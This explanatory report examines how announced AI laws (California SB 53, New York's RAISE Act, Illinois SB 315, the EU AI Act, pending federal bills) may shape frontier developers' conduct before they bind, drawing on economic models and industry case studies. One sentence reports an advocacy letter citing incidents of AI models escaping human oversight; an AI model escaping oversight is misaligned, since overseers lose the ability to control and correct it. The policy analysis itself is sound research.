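# Does announced future regulation change what AI developers do before it binds?

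## Announced rules and the ways a company can respond

An announced rule is one that a government has proposed or enacted but that does not yet apply to the companies it covers. Most regulation spends some time in this state. A legislature passes a law and sets a later binding date, the day from which companies must obey it. Until then, a company knows roughly what the law will require but faces no penalty for ignoring it. How companies use that time is an old question in environmental, financial and health regulation. It has also become a question in artificial intelligence (AI) since 2023, as the European Union, several US states and members of Congress have written rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. A developer that expects a rule might start the safety work early, and it might also try to change the rule.

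### The stages of a rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) went from threat to binding law in about fifteen months. A regulatory threat is a signal from government that it will legislate unless companies change their conduct. In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, State Senator Scott Wiener. He also commissioned a report to guide later lawmaking on frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS. This was a threat only in a loose sense, because Newsom named no condition that developers could meet to avoid a law, but any developer that followed news of the veto could expect another bill.

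The 2025 bill was much reduced. Wiener had dropped a duty to be able to shut a model down completely, safety protocols before training could begin, yearly outside audits, and fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025. It became binding 94 days later, on 1 January 2026, and from then on the state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation (National Law Review, *California's SB 53*, 2026).

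Enforcement can also begin after a rule becomes binding. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose AI models began in August 2025, but the European Commission's powers to enforce them began only in August 2026, so for a year the Commission could not punish developers who neglected them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) sets out this timetable for laboratory staff.

How to interpret a company's change in practice depends on whether the law has been enacted. A developer that changes its practice while a bill is pending risks preparing for a rule that never passes or that passes in a very different form. After enactment that risk is much smaller, and the same change may only mean that the company is preparing to comply on time.

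### Why the gap exists

Part of the reason is practical, since regulators have to write the detailed rules. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give a new Commerce Department official 180 days to write each of three sets of rules. These cover the minimum contents of a developer's safety policy, the licensing of outside verifiers, and the changes to a model or policy that trigger new duties. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) notes that New York has to designate an office inside its Department of Financial Services before anyone can administer the state's RAISE Act. Illinois will require yearly audits by independent experts, and developers cannot hire them until enough exist.

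The other part is bargaining, because the effective date is negotiable. Illinois lawmakers amended their bill to move its effective date from 2027 to 2028, the Daily Herald reported. Under the final text published by the Illinois General Assembly, the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a safety policy starts a year later. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so developers have just under eighteen months to prepare for its main duties, compared with three months under SB 53.

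Congress has enacted none of the federal bills. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, with a preemption clause under which federal law would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the immediate opposition to that clause. The FRONTIER Act grew out of the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, it too would have overridden the state frontier laws.

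By 4 December the proposals were firmer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a revised FRONTIER Act and two new bills. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models inside the companies. On 19 November its sponsors had released only an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after eighteen months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

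The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants, were due to begin on 2 August 2026, and companies had already planned for that date. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties, as the *National Law Review* reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

The table is current as of early December 2026. The New York and Illinois start dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

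| Rule | Announced | Binding date | State in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Enacted June 2024 | August 2025 | Applies; Commission enforcement powers date from August 2026 | CSIS; Kodama and Chen |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Enacted June 2024 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, by type of system | Postponed | *National Law Review* on the Omnibus |
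| California SB 1047 | Passed 2024 | None | Vetoed September 2024 | CSIS |
| California SB 53 | Signed 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | Applies | National Law Review |
| New York RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted, not yet binding | CSIS; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; safety policy and audits 1 January 2028 | Enacted, not yet binding | Greenberg Traurig; Davis Wright Tremaine |
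| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July 2026 | None | Bill, since revised | Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte; Hashim and colleagues |
| Federal MONITOR Act | Late 2026 | None | Bill | Hashim and colleagues |
| Federal SAFE AI Act | Outline 19 November 2026 | None; most duties would wait 18 months | Discussion draft | Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs; Hashim and colleagues |

### What the laws require

Most of these rules center on a developer's safety framework, its published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. A framework typically covers the dangerous abilities the developer tests for, what the developer does when it finds them, and how it protects a model's weights, the numerical parameters someone would need to copy the model.

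SB 53 requires such a framework from any "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The framework must describe how the company identifies and assesses catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must also cover the company's use of outside evaluators and recognised standards, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of using models inside the company. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days.

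The statute prescribes the topics a developer's framework must cover but largely leaves the content to the developer. It has force because a company must comply with the framework it publishes, and Kodama and Chen point out that breaking it is a violation that can bring a fine. Developers also have some smaller duties. They must publish a report with each new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger), and give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns.

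The RAISE Act is close to SB 53 in substance. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, requires a more detailed framework, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois uses the same template and adds a yearly independent audit.

The EU regime covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the California threshold, and adds harmful manipulation to the risks that developers must manage. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Companies that sign it commit to using independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, and to protecting model weights from at least insiders and non-state attackers. Meta declined to sign, so it has to satisfy the Commission by other means.

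### What a company can do before the date

Anticipatory compliance means meeting a rule's requirements before its binding date. For example, a developer could hire an independent auditor in 2026, although Illinois will not require one until 2028. A company may do this simply because audits and reporting channels take time to set up, and waiting until the last day risks a fine.

Forestalling, in which a company acts voluntarily so that government will not legislate or will legislate more weakly, can look identical from outside. Political scientists use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the way possible state intervention influences private self-regulation. A possible recent example is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed with the White House in September 2026, promising independent audits and stronger internal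 controls. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick with self-regulation for now. It is harder to tell whether the signatories wanted to prevent a statute, since few chief executives would refuse such a request from a president.

A company can also use strategic lobbying, which means trying to change a rule's content, timing or likelihood to its own advantage. Delaying a rule is worth money even if nothing else about it changes. A developer that dislikes a state law can press for federal preemption and, if it succeeds, never have to comply with the state law.

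Symbolic compliance means adopting documents or labels that look like compliance without changing the underlying conduct. A thin framework that touches on every required topic may satisfy the text of SB 53. Making published promises enforceable could even make the problem worse. Before the binding date, a developer that breaks an ambitious promise faces only embarrassment. Afterwards, breaking one can cost it $1 million, so a careful legal department has a reason to remove ambitious promises in advance, producing a document that would conform better to the law but commit the company to less.

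Where a duty applies to new products, some companies may hurry to release them just before the binding date to avoid it. The gain under SB 53 was small, since a company that launched a model in December 2025 avoided little more than a transparency report. The gain could be large under a licensing law like the MONITOR Act.

A developer could instead leave the market, for example by withholding a model from the EU, whose law covers models deployed there. Leaving is less plausible under the American state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that California, New York and Illinois have together created a de facto national standard, because developers will want to operate in those states and across the country.

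Waiting is the cheapest response, and it can be sensible. The less certain a rule is, the more a company saves on average by waiting. The Digital Omnibus delayed the EU's high-risk duties by sixteen months or more, so companies that had prepared for August 2026 had spent money earlier than they needed to. State AI laws have been similarly uncertain since December 2025, when an executive order created a federal task force to challenge them in court.

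A company can combine these responses. CSIS describes how Anthropic published a proposed transparency framework for legislators while the main state bills were under discussion. A developer that already has a safety framework and urges lawmakers to require one from every developer is both complying early and lobbying, and the resulting law would burden its less prepared rivals more. In a large company, the security team may prepare for a rule while the policy team tries to delay it. Evidence that a company lobbied or changed its safety practices therefore does not rule out that it did both.

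### Separating the rule's effect from other causes

A developer that hires an outside safety auditor in December 2026 might be complying early with the Illinois audit duty, then a year away, or responding to something else. The White House has set 31 December as the deadline for signatories of the Joint Commitment to hire such auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The FRONTIER Act, which has its own audit duty, has also been before Congress since July.

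The summer's accidents put pressure on both lawmakers and developers. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups cited a wave of incidents, including models that escaped human oversight, as grounds for binding federal standards. The same incidents gave developers reasons to tighten controls. Customers may have asked questions, lawyers may have warned of liability, and a rival's new safeguards may have made a company's own look poor. When an incident pushes both lawmakers and companies to act, legislation and better practice will appear together even if neither affects the other.

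Company practice can also shape the law. In codification, legislators write into law what companies already do, so early compliance requires little change. CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". Leading developers signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which include publishing a safety framework, in May 2024, sixteen months before Newsom signed SB 53. A naive count would treat a framework from that period as early compliance with SB 53, even though the statute did not yet exist.

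However, the company practice that later laws copied may itself have been a response to an earlier threat of regulation, so codification does not prove the sceptic right. Companies made the Seoul promises while the EU was completing its AI Act and California was debating SB 1047.

A convincing test would compare companies that a coming rule will cover with similar companies that it will not, before and after the announcement. Economists call the calculation a difference-in-differences:

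effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

In a hypothetical example, the share of companies using outside evaluators rises from 30% to 70% in the covered group and from 30% to 55% in the uncovered group. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference between these increases, 40 − 25 = 15 percentage points. The other 25 points are attributed to causes that affected both groups. This method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule, and that the rule has not influenced the uncovered group. The outcome also has to be conduct, such as how long evaluators had with a model before release, because a count of published documents would include symbolic compliance. If the covered group consists of volunteers, selection can bias the estimate, because companies that volunteer differ from the rest to begin with and are often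 already safer.

This design suits frontier AI poorly because it is hard to find a comparison group that the rules don't affect. KPMG observes that only a few companies may currently meet the state thresholds. Companies just below the thresholds are smaller and train weaker models, and the largest developers face both the EU and California rules.

Comparing practices within one company avoids some of these problems. A July 2025 amendment to SB 53 would have required developers to retain a third-party evaluator, but the final text dropped the requirement. If developers had expanded outside evaluation while the requirement was in the bill and cut back after it was removed, but kept working on the duties that remained, the bill would be the most likely explanation, since there is no reason to expect customer pressure or incidents to have followed the same timing. This inference would be weaker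 if lawmakers kept only the duties that developers were already taking up, which they may have done. Similarly, if preparation slows after a rule's effective date is postponed, the preparation was probably a response to that date. Even so, these comparisons cover only a handful of companies, and firmer estimates have to come from industries where a rule covered hundreds of plants or firms and exempted similar ones.

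## Formal models of regulatory threats

By the early 2000s, companies around the world had signed hundreds of voluntary agreements to cut pollution, some under an explicit threat of government action. German energy companies signed theirs while facing a possible carbon tax, as Dawson and Segerson (2003) note in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. Economists built models to study whether such agreements could do as much good as a law. The models concern pollution, but their algebra also applies to safety testing, security or any other effort that costs a company money and mostly benefits other people. Researchers can use it to calculate how much effort a threat will produce and when a company would do better to weaken the threat.

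### What a threat can buy

Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, began with one regulator and one firm negotiating over how much pollution the firm will cut. If they agree, no law follows; otherwise, a law follows with probability p. This probability measures the credibility of the threat, which political scientists who write about a "shadow of hierarchy" usually leave unmeasured.

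Suppose that safety effort a costs the firm a² and is worth 20a to society. The net benefit, W(a) = 20a − a², is largest at a = 10, where the marginal cost of effort equals its marginal benefit. A well-informed legislature would require a = 10, which would cost the firm 100 and leave society with a net benefit of 100. Let p be 50%.

The firm will accept an agreement if its certain cost is no more than the average cost of refusing:

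a² ≤ 100p, so a ≤ 10√p = 7.07

The government will accept if the agreement is worth at least as much as the chance of a law:

20a − a² ≥ 100p, so a ≥ 10(1 − √(1 − p)) = 2.93

Both sides gain from any effort between 2.93 and 7.07. At a = 5, the firm pays 25 instead of an average of 50, and society gets 75 instead of an average of 50. Each additional unit of effort costs the firm more and adds less net benefit for society, so both prefer a moderate amount for certain to a gamble between 10 and nothing. Segerson and Miceli proved that with a single firm, an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. They also found that effort under the agreement generally rises with the probability of the law.

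Bargaining power determines where in the range the two sides settle. A firm that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will offer 2.93, which costs it 8.6. A government that can make one will demand 7.07, which costs the firm 50. The same threat can therefore lead one firm to provide more than twice as much safety as another.

A firm's willingness to cooperate depends on how far cooperation reduces the chance of a law. If a chance q remains even after an agreement, the firm will accept only a² ≤ 100(p − q)/(1 − q). With p at 50%, raising q from zero to 30% lowers the limit on a from 7.07 to 5.35. The limit is zero when q equals p, as with an enacted statute that everyone expects to survive. The company cannot forestall that duty, so only the ordinary reasons to prepare early remain. These models therefore apply better to a pending bill like the FRONTIER Act than to the Illinois audit duty.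 They also apply to an enacted rule if lawmakers might postpone or weaken it, as the EU did with its high-risk duties.

### When lobbying pays better than safety

Segerson and Miceli took the probability of a law, p, as given. If the firm can lobby p down from 50% to 20%, the range of acceptable agreements drops to between 1.06 and 4.47.

| Who has the bargaining power | Effort at 50% | Effort at 20% | Firm's saving | Society's loss |
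|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | 2.93 | 1.06 | 8.6 − 1.1 = 7.5 | 50 − 20 = 30 |
| The government | 7.07 | 4.47 | 50 − 20 = 30 | 91 − 69 = 22 |

The firm should lobby if the campaign costs less than it would save the firm. A firm that faces a strong government has four times as much to gain from lobbying as one that can dictate terms. Lobbying by a firm that can dictate terms does more damage per unit saved, since the firm gains 7.5 while society as a whole loses 30.

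A stronger threat also makes lobbying more attractive to a firm that has the bargaining power. Lowering the chance of a law by one percentage point saves such a firm about 0.1 when the law is 20% likely, 0.4 at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. If the government has the bargaining power, the saving is always 1. An announcement that makes a law look likely should therefore lead to more safety effort and, if the firm has the bargaining power, more lobbying.

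Safety work can itself make a law less likely. Fleckinger and Glachant (2010), in *Negotiating a Voluntary Agreement when Firms Self-Regulate*, let the firm move first, with a voluntary effort r. The regulator then decides how hard to push for a law, and a firm that has already improved leaves less to push for. To put this into the example, suppose that securing a probability p costs the government 100p² in staff time and political favours. It will push until the next bit of probability costs as much as it brings:

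200p = W(10) − W(r) = (10 − r)²

With no voluntary effort this gives the original 50%. With r = 3.68 it gives 20%, the level that lobbying achieved above.

The firm can reduce the chance of a law to 20% by lobbying or by doing safety work. Either way, the law costs it 0.2 × 100 = 20 on average. Lobbying adds its own cost to that. Safety work adds 13.5 in the 80% of cases where no law passes, or 0.8 × 13.5 = 10.8 on average, for a total of 30.8. Lobbying is therefore cheaper only if it costs less than 10.8. Both options can cost less than doing nothing, which costs 50 on average.

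If the government can only legislate, the voluntary effort raises society's expected net benefit from 25 to 64, after subtracting the cost of the push. If the government would otherwise have negotiated an agreement from a position of strength, the most it can extract falls from 7.07 to 5.55, and net benefit falls from 91 to 80. Fleckinger and Glachant found more generally that self-regulation helps when it precedes a law but hurts when it precedes a negotiated deal, because it weakens the threat behind the deal. The result is somewhat fragile, since they also found that self-regulation made no difference to welfare in a variant where the regulator can influence the strictness of the law but not its probability.

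### Keeping the public out of politics

The pressure for a law often comes from citizens, who must first organise. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a three-stage game. Firms first choose a level of voluntary pollution control that they cannot reverse, for instance because they build it into their plants. Consumers then decide whether to organise, which takes effort, including learning about the problem and agreeing on what to ask for. If they organise, consumers and firms both lobby, and a rule results. Finally, the firms compete in the market.

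The firms' aim is to leave consumers just satisfied enough to stay at home. To continue the example, suppose that citizens judge effort by the same net benefit W, and that organising costs them F and brings a 50% chance of a law requiring 10. They will stay at home if

W(r) ≥ 50 + 0.5 × W(r) − F, so r ≥ 10 − √(2F)

| Cost of organising (F) | Voluntary effort needed | Cost to the firm | What the firm does |
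|---|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 0 | 0 | Nothing, since nobody will organise |
| 32 | 2 | 4 | Forestalls |
| 18 | 4 | 16 | Forestalls |
| 8 | 6 | 36 | Forestalls |
| 2 | 8 | 64 | Nothing, since risking the law costs only 50 |

Voluntary effort rises as organising gets easier, then collapses once F falls below about 4.3. Maxwell and colleagues proved that a middle range like this one exists, though in their model effort collapses below that range only under some conditions. They concluded that a government that subsidises citizens' groups could push firms past the point where forestalling regulation is worthwhile, leaving both sides worse off.

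They also asked whether citizens lose when firms' voluntary effort keeps them from fighting for regulation. They found that citizens do not, under the main assumption that one side's lobbying has little effect on how well the other's works. In that case, voluntary effort raises the total that firms would have to do after a political fight, so citizens who still choose not to fight must be content with the voluntary effort alone. This is a modest standard, because the fight would itself produce a rule weaker than the best one for society, and forestalling it can lead to an outcome even further from the best rule.

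To test the theory, Maxwell and colleagues used American data on seventeen toxic chemicals whose release was then unregulated. Releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation-group members per resident had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped. But membership is an imperfect measure of regulatory threat, because the same people could have boycotted a polluter or embarrassed it in the local press.

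Advocacy groups for AI safety already exist and write to Senate leaders, so they have already paid much of the cost of organising. If the example applies to AI, developers could be near the bottom of the table, where a company may prefer to risk legislation.

### Promises without a penalty

In all the models so far, the firm keeps its promise. But most real agreements are not legally binding, so a government that discovers a breach can only go back to the legislature. Glachant (2004) models this weak enforcement in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*, and also lets the firm lobby the legislature.

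The legislator in this model gives weight w to social welfare and 1 − w to campaign contributions. With the example's costs, the firm's best contribution lowers the requirement from 10 to 10w, and the weakened law and the contribution together cost the firm 100w. If w is one half, the law requires 5, which costs the firm 25, and the contribution costs another 25. The firm would therefore accept an agreement up to 7.07, as before. The government wants at least 5, because it would get that from the weakened law. Both are better off with any agreement between 5 and 7.07 than with the law, because the firm saves its contribution and the government gets a stricter requirement than it would after lobbying.

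The difficulty is that punishment comes late. Let d be the value today of one unit of cost that arrives after a breach. The firm keeps its promise only if

a² ≤ d × 100w

The highest effort it will deliver is 6.32 when d is 0.8, 5 when d is 0.5 (the same as under the weakened law), and 3.87 when d is 0.3. In this example, the agreement beats the law only when d is greater than w. Glachant's later article, *Non-Binding Voluntary Agreements*, likewise finds that unenforceable agreements can improve on legislation when lobbying is very effective and neither side discounts the future heavily.

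Many AI developers probably discount future regulation heavily. A company that believes the next two years will decide who leads the market has a low discount factor d, so a law that might arrive in three years will do little to make it keep a promise.

In Glachant's model, signing an agreement costs a firm nothing and postpones the law, so a firm gains by signing even an agreement it intends to break. With a discount factor of d = 0.8, the delay reduces the law's cost to the firm from 50 to 40 in today's terms. The number of companies that sign a set of commitments is therefore weak evidence that the commitments will change anything.

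### Free riding among several firms

When a government threatens a whole industry with regulation, each firm would like the others to do the work of removing the threat. Suppose there are two firms with the same costs as before, and the government says that unless their combined effort reaches 7, it will seek a law requiring 10 from each, with a 50% chance of success. Sharing the work equally would cost each firm 12.25. But if one firm does nothing, the other will still prefer to do all 7 alone, because that costs 49, while the threatened law has an expected cost of 50. Each firm would like to be the idle one, and the stable outcome is that one firm does everything, which meets the target at a total cost of 49 instead of 24.5.

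Dawson and Segerson modeled an industry with any number of identical firms under the threat of an emissions tax. They proved that some firms cut emissions voluntarily while the rest free ride, and the industry still meets its target. Profits are higher than under the tax, but so is the total cost of the clean-up, because too few firms are doing it.

A harder target removes the free riding in the example but risks producing no effort at all. If the two firms must reach a combined 10, neither will do it alone, since that would cost 100. An agreement in which both do 5 is stable because the target would be missed if either firm did less. An outcome in which neither does anything is also stable.

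Maxwell and colleagues found that free riding shrinks the range of cases in which firms can forestall a law. They suggested that competition authorities let firms coordinate their voluntary efforts. In their model, having more firms did not necessarily make forestalling a law harder, because it could also reduce the effort needed.

Free riding is probably more damaging in frontier AI than in these models. Pollution adds up, so a clean factory can offset a dirty one. But extra testing at one AI developer does not make another's untested model safer, and an accident with that model could lead to a strict law for both. A careful developer therefore has a selfish reason to want a law that binds its rivals, because it cannot remove the threat through its own efforts.

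### Holding back so that the rule fails

A firm can also defeat an announced rule by staying unprepared. Gersbach and Glazer, in *Markets and regulatory hold-up problems*, considered rules that make sense only if firms have first made irreversible investments to reduce the cost of compliance. Suppose the required effort is worth 200 to society and costs 100 if the firm has already built testing tools, but 300 if it has not. The rule brings a net benefit of 100 with the tools and a net loss of 100 without them, so a sensible government drops it if the firm has not built them. The firm therefore avoids paying for either the tools or compliance by not building the tools.

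This is the reverse of anticipatory compliance, since the announcement discourages the investment that would make the rule workable. Gersbach and Glazer showed that an emissions tax may not solve the problem but tradeable permits can. Permits can lead every firm to invest and the government to go ahead with the rule, even if no firm trades one. Presumably this is because a firm that doesn't invest can buy permits from those that did, so it can no longer make the rule unaffordable by holding back. Frontier safety has no obvious equivalent, because a developer with poor security cannot buy a share of a rival's good security. With so few developers, one large holdout may be enough to make a rule look impractical.

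A firm's response to announced regulation also depends on what it expects other firms to do. In a model of greenhouse gas rules, Karp (2008) found that firms expecting a direct mandate copied each other's investment decisions, so the same announcement could lead to more than one outcome. By that logic, an AI developer that sees its rivals hiring auditors should expect a planned audit requirement to take effect, and should hire auditors too.

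In *Market Power Is Power* (Gratton and Lee, 2026), voters can regulate before a firm chooses its technology, but they can also repeal the rule afterwards by a simple majority. For example, a product might harm everyone by 3. One design costs 5 to make, or 6 under regulation. Another costs 5.5, or 12 under regulation. Voters who buy the first design will regulate it, since they pay at most 1 more and avoid a harm of 3. Voters who buy the second will leave it unregulated, because regulation could add 6.5 to the price. The firm does better with the second design unregulated, at 5.5, than with the first regulated, at 6, so it deliberately chooses the design that is harder to regulate.

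The firm can do this without lobbyists, but it needs enough customers among the voters, the ability to pass costs on to them, and a profit margin wide enough to afford the worse design. Announcing the rule earlier does not help, because both the firm and the voters know that voters can repeal it. Gratton and Lee concluded that the remedy is commitment, through rules that only a supermajority can change or independent oversight with the same protection. They mention AI only in passing, as a field where regulation has mostly come after the technology. An AI developer could still use the firm's strategy by designing popular features that a safety rule would disable.

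### Voluntary commitments in an AI race

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models AI developers directly. Two developers race through a fixed number of steps towards a large prize. At each step, a safe developer pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe one pays nothing and moves at a speed s greater than 1. Unsafe development carries a risk R of a disaster that wipes out the unsafe developer's gains. The paper then simulates a population of developers who tend to copy whichever strategy has been earning more.

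Two unsafe developers do better as a pair than two safe ones if (1 − R) × s is greater than 1, which at s = 1.5 means R is below 33%. But an unsafe developer takes the whole prize against a safe rival, so unsafe behaviour keeps spreading until R reaches 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% at the same s. Private and collective interests therefore conflict only when R is between 33% and 78%.

In an earlier version of the model, developers punished all unsafe conduct. That helped in the middle zone, but it also suppressed fast development in the low-risk zone, where such development is beneficial in the model. A regulator could avoid this by punishing only in the middle zone, but would have to know R and s in advance. Han and colleagues therefore let developers choose whether to promise safety before the race. The promise takes effect only if both make it, and a developer that breaks it is slowed by a penalty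 from its partner or an outside institution. Developers that promise nothing face no penalty. With these sanctions, voluntary commitments led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short race Han and colleagues considered. Safe developers did well because they could decline to take precautions unless their partner also promised safety.

The case against a general rule depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster. In this model, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. At s = 1.5, a 30% chance of disaster counts as worth taking, since 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. If a disaster also harmed the public, society would prefer caution in much of the low-risk zone, and developers who declined to promise anything would be free to ignore that preference. The model also contains no pending law, so it is more useful for studying how to enforce promises than whether announcements produce them.

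### Where the assumptions fit badly

The worked example assumes that everyone knows what safety costs, but in practice a developer knows far more about this than a legislator does and can exaggerate the cost. Suppose it persuades the government that effort costs 2a² when the true cost is a². The government now thinks that the right requirement is 5, and that the firm will accept at most 3.54 to avoid a 50% chance of it. The true cost of that effort is 12.5, compared with 50 for an honest firm facing a strong government. Exaggerating therefore saves the firm 37.5, which is more than the 30 it gained by lobbying to reduce the chance of a law to 20%. A policy team may get more from disputing what a rule would cost than from opposing the rule.

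The models also assume a single government. A developer that makes a deal with the White House could still be regulated by California, New York, Illinois and the EU. If the chance that some American government will legislate is 50% without a federal deal and 30% with one, because the states could still act, the firm will agree to a voluntary safety level of at most 5.35, as calculated earlier. Federal preemption of state laws would remove the remaining 30% and restore the limit to 7.07. The federal government could therefore get more voluntary safety by offering preemption in exchange, but the country would lose the chance of stronger state laws.

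The White House's Joint Commitment is only "morally binding", so it fits Glachant's model, in which a promise is no more effective than the threat behind it. SB 53 is closer to the model by Han and colleagues, because developers can be fined for breaking their promises. However, every promise in that model has the same content, whereas SB 53 lets developers decide most of what they promise.

Finally, in most of these models, lawmakers know the right level of effort, even if lobbying then pulls them away from it. If lawmakers instead codify existing industry practice, a company that improves its practice early may also raise the standard it will later have to meet. This gives developers a reason to wait, except for one so far ahead that the law would mainly burden its rivals.

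## Case studies of industries that regulated themselves under threat of law

Economists can assume a probability that a law will pass when they model how a firm should respond, but researchers who study real threats have to find out how likely the industry thought the law was, usually from interviews and official papers and occasionally from a company's archive. Many of the best-known cases come from the European Union in the 1990s and 2000s, when the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, was trying out voluntary agreements as an alternative to directives. Industries knew that a directive could follow if talks failed.

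### The shadow of hierarchy

Kazama, a political scientist at Doshisha University, traces the phrase "shadow of hierarchy" to work that Fritz Scharpf published in 1993 and 1997. In *Positive und negative Koordination in Verhandlungssystemen* (1993), Scharpf tried to explain why people coordinate more than markets, hierarchies and community ties seem to account for. Scharpf's answer was that many negotiations take place within a larger hierarchy or a lasting network of cooperation, which widens the range of useful deals and discourages deals that harm outsiders.

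*The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (Héritier and Lehmkuhl, 2008) applies this general idea to regulation. In this account, legislators threaten to pass an adverse law unless the affected companies change their behaviour. The companies then regulate themselves, and keep doing so, to give the legislators no reason to act. Their response depends on how likely they think the law is.

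Héritier and Lehmkuhl judged success by the decisions an industry took and its first steps to carry them out, such as spending money or hiring staff. They left out the long-term effect on behaviour. By that measure, an AI developer that publishes a safety framework and hires people to run it would count as a success before anyone knows whether its models are safer.

*Legislative Threats* (Halfteck, 2006) developed a similar theory for American law, with ten case studies. Halfteck pointed out that a legislative threat contains a promise, since legislators must also be willing to drop the law if companies comply. Companies are more likely to believe a threat if legislators have committed themselves in advance, have a reputation for following through, or are emotionally invested in the issue.

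Halfteck thought threats controlled behaviour well, but objected that they let legislators escape the constitutional checks on making law. A legislator without a majority can use a threat to change policy while avoiding a presidential veto and judicial review. Halfteck preferred a statute that takes effect only after a delay and expires under stated conditions. Companies would still have time to act before the statute bound them, but the legislature would have to vote on it first.

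The hypothesis also requires a capable government. Börzel's *Governance with/out Government* (2010) gives several reasons why companies rarely regulate themselves without one. Negotiating a common policy is expensive, each company is tempted to break its promise later, and trade associations can seldom punish members who do. The more easily a government can impose a rule, the more reason companies have to cooperate, but the less the government needs their cooperation. A weak government needs their cooperation badly but has little to threaten them with, and companies with better information may end up steering its policy.

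Börzel and Risse argued in *Governance without a state* (2010) that other pressures can sometimes replace the threat of law where states are weak. Their later book, *Effective Governance Under Anarchy* (2021), emphasises fair institutions, leaders people accept as legitimate, and trust among citizens. None of these would obviously make a company reveal its safety test results.

A rich country can be weak in this sense in a single technical field. If its officials cannot tell a good safety test from a poor one, they depend on developers' advice and will struggle to make a threat of regulation that developers take seriously. Hiring technical staff could strengthen the threat even if the proposed law stays the same.

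### Plastics and paper

Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, compared environmental agreements on recycling in two European industries, PVC plastic and paper. Officials needed technical knowledge from both industries. The PVC industry faced the threat of new legislation, and the paper industry the threat of stricter legislation.

Héritier and Eckert concluded that the threat of legislation prompted both the PVC and paper industries to make agreements to regulate themselves. Campaigns by environmental groups mattered only in the PVC case, so they cannot explain why the paper industry acted too.

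Once the industries had averted legislation, however, the Commission did little to make sure they kept their commitments. It did not monitor them strictly, punish failure or officially recognise their standards. Its environment department would have preferred a law, while its enterprise department favoured self-regulation. This split made it less believable that the Commission would propose a law if the agreements fell short.

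Self-regulation of PVC was ineffective, while the paper agreement worked better because companies had strong market incentives to carry it out, presumably since used paper is a valuable raw material. Héritier and Eckert inferred that a threat is needed to bring companies to an agreement and then, at least in a weak form, to make them carry it out. Monitoring by campaign groups did not substitute for the threat.

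If a government drops a bill in exchange for promises, the paper case suggests that companies might still keep the ones that serve their commercial interests. An AI developer would probably go on protecting its model weights from thieves even if every pending bill failed, because it has a commercial reason to do so. It has much less commercial reason to delay a profitable release for another month of testing.

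### The common container

In European freight, an industry agreement collapsed after a credible threat of legislation that was supposed to help it. *Political Contestation in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Meyer, 2012) reconstructs the episode from documents and 18 interviews. It concerns intermodal transport, which moves goods in the same container by road, rail and water. The standard international container wastes space when loaded with European pallets, so European operators had built their own containers. Road, rail and water companies each followed their own preferences, and many of the containers were incompatible.

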